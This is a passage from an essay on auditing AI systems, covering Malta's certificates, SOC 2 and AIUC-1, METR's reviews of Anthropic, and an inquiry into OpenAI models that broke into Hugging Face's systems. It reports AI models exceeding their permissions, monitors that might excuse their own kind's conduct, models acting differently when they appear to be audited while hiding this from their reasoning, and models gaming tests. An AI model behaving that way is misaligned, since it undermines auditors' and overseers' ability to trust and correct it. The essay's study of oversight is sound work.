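If every change cancelled the whole certificate, though, suppliers would hesitate to repair faults. Brundage and colleagues would reduce some of that hesitation by checking different things on different schedules. Auditors would examine a company's management and safety culture periodically, review a system after a new release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for settings that can change daily. Changing the alarm threshold in a triage tool would then cancel the findings about missed patients but not those about the supplier's incident reporting.

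### Malta's certificates

Malta set up a state certification scheme for technology before the EU had its AI Act. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority began with blockchain software and later added critical systems and AI. In *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues (2021) believed the scheme was the first national one of its kind for AI. Three of the paper's six authors held senior posts at the authority, and two worked for the accounting firm KPMG.

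In Malta, the first audit examines a system's design and tests it before launch. A second audit uses live data to check whether the system behaves in use as its developer described. The certificate therefore confirms that the system matches its description. A mediocre triage tool could pass if its developer described it accurately, unless the health authority had set a limit on how many patients it could miss.

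The scheme also includes what Ellul and colleagues call a harness, a layer of software that keeps a system within agreed limits whatever it has learned. For example, a harness could limit drug doses. This would protect patients from some errors that nobody predicted, but a dose within the limit can still be wrong for the patient.

The scheme is mainly voluntary, and other regulators decide when to make it compulsory. Malta's financial regulator required the audits for cryptocurrency businesses, and the health authority required one for the national COVID-19 tracing app. Neither case mainly involved AI, so they are weak evidence of demand for AI certificates, but they do suggest that a sector's own regulator can create demand. Ellul and colleagues prefer this arrangement because it regulates an activity, such as deciding who gets a loan, regardless of whether a person or a program does it.

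### SOC 2, AIUC-1 and working controls

Businesses that buy online software already ask for audits that cover several months. The most common is SOC 2, in which an independent accountant examines a company's controls under criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Controls are routines for preventing and catching problems, such as requiring two people to approve each software update. For a Type I report, the accountant judges whether the controls were well designed on a given date. For a Type II report, the accountant tests whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

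A twelve-month Type II report shows whether a supplier's controls worked over the year, not how well its product performed in use. Suppose the supplier of a triage tool has a rule to test every update on 1,000 old cases before release. The accountant picks 25 updates and finds that the supplier ran the test each time. This shows that the control was working, but not how many patients the tool ranked too low. If the 1,000 old cases were all easy, the control could work perfectly while the tool failed badly. Epic's first sepsis model missed two-thirds of the cases in Michigan, which could have happened even with flawless paperwork.

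Even the evidence about the control is limited. With 25 updates checked and none at fault, the 95% upper bound on the share of updates that skipped the test is

1 − 0.05^(1/25) = 11%.

If the supplier skipped the test for one update in 20, there would still be a 28% chance that the sample included none of those updates. That risk may be acceptable for a routine backed by other safeguards.

AIUC-1, a newer scheme from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), certifies AI agents and includes technical tests of how they behave. In 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs SOC 2 with AIUC-1 certification and repeats the technical tests every quarter. Desai, whose firm sells AI assessments, calls it a promising step.

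| Scheme | What a good result confirms |
|---|---|
| Malta's second audit | The live system behaves as its developer described |
| SOC 2 Type II | The company's controls worked during the period |
| AIUC-1 | The agent and its safeguards met the standard's requirements when tested |

The pairing comes closer to a year of monitored use than either scheme alone, because someone examines both the company's routines and the agent's behaviour several times a year. If an update introduces a fault on a random day, the next quarterly test is on average six and a half weeks away. If each test has a 50% chance of finding the fault, finding it takes about 20 weeks on average.

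None of these schemes measures how often an AI system fails in real use. If an agent passes 1,000 test tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 1,000 for tasks of that kind, but customers may give it other work. To get a service record from the joint offering, auditors would also have to record how much the agent was used and check a random sample of its decisions for errors.

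### METR's reviews and their terms

METR has worked under very different terms, even with the same company. Its first assessment across several companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, looked at AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR did not design that exercise to hold the companies robustly to account. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

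Anthropic has given six METR staff company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could examine | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot at four companies, February–March | Risks from internal AI agents during one month | Could not block the public report |
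| Misalignment review, October | Only Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| Research acceleration, November | Extensive non-public data | Could redact non-public information, and did |
| Team inside Anthropic, announced in October | Nearly everything the company's own risk team can use | No veto over METR's risk analysis |

The October review shows how much an auditor can learn from a single document. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. Jurkovic and colleagues judged the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

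METR found that risk was low because the models could do little harm, even though the safeguards were weak. Someone who read only the headline conclusion might think it had found the models trustworthy. A hospital could similarly accept a ventilator program because it only suggests settings, but that assurance would no longer apply once the hospital let the program change the settings itself.

An assurance based on limited capabilities also needs frequent renewal. The October review came out more than three months after the July date its conclusion applied to. By then, METR had already published a September summary of its tests on a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

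### What withheld evidence did to readers

METR read the private version of Anthropic's risk report, which included examples that the public version left out. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders who checked only the published argument would therefore have come away too confident, however closely they read it.

The estimates of research speed show how an accurate statement can still give readers the wrong impression. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but also called an overall speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated from the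 private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress.

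METR's November assessment did not give readers all the evidence either, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other developers, which is a reasonable worry if the evidence describes research methods. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore knew what kinds of evidence were missing, but they had to trust METR's reading of it. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

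Redactions can be minor enough for readers to accept. For a review in March 2026, METR (2026) received a version of an Anthropic report that contained five passages missing from the public one. The number of redactions matters less than whether the conclusion depends on them. A certification rule could require the auditor to state whether each finding depends on redacted text and to give a regulator the full report. A second auditor could then test the conclusion without making the company's secrets public.

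### The Hugging Face inquiry and its free credits

In 2026 OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research investigated, using an estimated $400,000 of OpenAI credits to run AI models for the work (Perrigo, 2026, *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*). OpenAI provided the credits for free, and the investigators used a model from the same family as the models that broke in (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). The investigators warned that relying on AI could weaken their inquiry.

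An AI agent can produce far more text than a team of people can read, so investigators use another model to search the transcripts. If that model comes from the same family as the agent, flaws in their training may have given both the same blind spots. In the worst case, the model doing the search might overlook or excuse conduct that it would engage in itself.

Investigators can check a random sample of the transcripts the model clears. If it clears 100,000 and they read 300 without finding anything wrong, then by the rule of three, up to 1% of the cleared transcripts, or 1,000, could still contain misconduct. A second model from a different developer would help, although the investigated company might object to sending its logs to a competitor.

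The free credits are the easier problem to solve. METR could probably have paid for the $400,000 in credits by giving up some other work, since that is less than 0.6% of the roughly $71 million in commitments it raised in the six months to August 2026. A regulator's levy could pay for credits for auditors without wealthy donors. But OpenAI would still control who may use its models, and it is hard to investigate those models without running them.

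### How independent is METR?

METR's funding rules are stricter than those for the auditors described in earlier sections. Most of its income comes from donations, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted money from AI companies, and it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or donations made at their direction. It does accept large amounts of free model use from the companies it assesses, which it discloses.

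METR therefore has no audit fee to lose. In the earlier formula for an auditor's incentives, V was the value of future work that an auditor might lose by reporting honestly. For METR, V is mainly the value of access to the leading companies, because an evaluator without that access has much less to publish. Anthropic could reduce METR's access after an unfavourable report.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest.

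Placing evaluators inside a company may strengthen those ties. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the arrangement in September 2026 and compared it to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that it was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo also expects evaluators to find criticism harder once they have befriended the staff. Bank supervisors face the same temptation, but they have legal powers and the bank cannot remove them.

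Amodei has said that Anthropic may redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but may not redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Edwards still expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial. An outside referee, such as a regulator with security clearance, would be better placed to settle disputes than either party.

METR's published record is reasonable evidence that it can criticise a company it depends on for access. METR called a central part of Anthropic's risk report inadequate while Anthropic still had a veto, which Anthropic did not use. METR also told readers when most of the best evidence was missing. The record cannot show whether METR softened other criticisms. A second team repeating part of the work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, would provide better evidence.

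METR has said in the past that it did not mean to claim it had audited anyone. A voluntary evaluator can inform the public even if it cannot withhold a certificate, but a rule for critical sectors would need an auditor with a guaranteed right of access and a regulator able to act on the findings.

### How many auditors there are, and what they cost

Few people can do this work, and there is no official count of them. METR's website lists 25 technical staff in addition to its leaders. If six evaluators worked on site at each of the four companies in its pilot, METR would need 24 people, which would leave almost none of its technical staff to audit AI in hospitals or power grids.

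Chiodo argues that an audit team should match the development team role for role, because it cannot properly audit a role it lacks. By that standard, auditing a triage tool would require people who understand data engineering, model training, hospital software and emergency medicine. Few small firms employ all of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia, and they recommend an accreditation programme with separate endorsements for specialties. They also want a body to check the quality of audits, modelled on the American one that inspects company auditors.

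Reliable prices for AI audits are scarce. The $400,000 in Hugging Face credits used to investigate a major break-in was more than 40 times the European Commission's highest estimate for verifying an average high-risk system. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because investigating a major break-in takes far more work than checking a system that forecasts demand. But the $400,000 excluded salaries, and it suggests that computing could become a large part of the cost of any audit that involves reviewing millions of an agent's actions.

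High fixed costs would favour large suppliers, as Desai also notes. An audit that costs $400,000 adds $400 per site for a supplier with 1,000 sites and $40,000 for a start-up with ten. Regulators could keep costs down by requiring less work for lower-risk uses, or by letting small suppliers share test cases and infrastructure.

### Whether methods keep pace with models

More auditors would not be enough if they lacked reliable methods. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that enthusiasm for auditing exceeds what the science can yet support. Cotra notes that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A good score on a company's own tests may only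 mean that the model learned during training to do well on them.

A model's behavior can also change depending on who is auditing it. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, reported that leading models behaved differently on the same task depending on who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the effect harder for an auditor to notice.

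Chiodo proposes sampling a model's work when it does not detect that it is being observed. A year of hospital logs would provide such samples, as long as the model could not detect the monitoring. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of past use do not help auditors anticipate new problems. Both points seem right, so there is good reason to combine logs with tests that create rare and dangerous situations.

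These difficulties mostly concern general-purpose models and the agents built on them. Auditors could start with narrower systems, such as software that reads X-rays, whose errors they already know how to measure. An agent with broad control over a power grid would need a longer period of supervised use and methods that auditors do not yet have.
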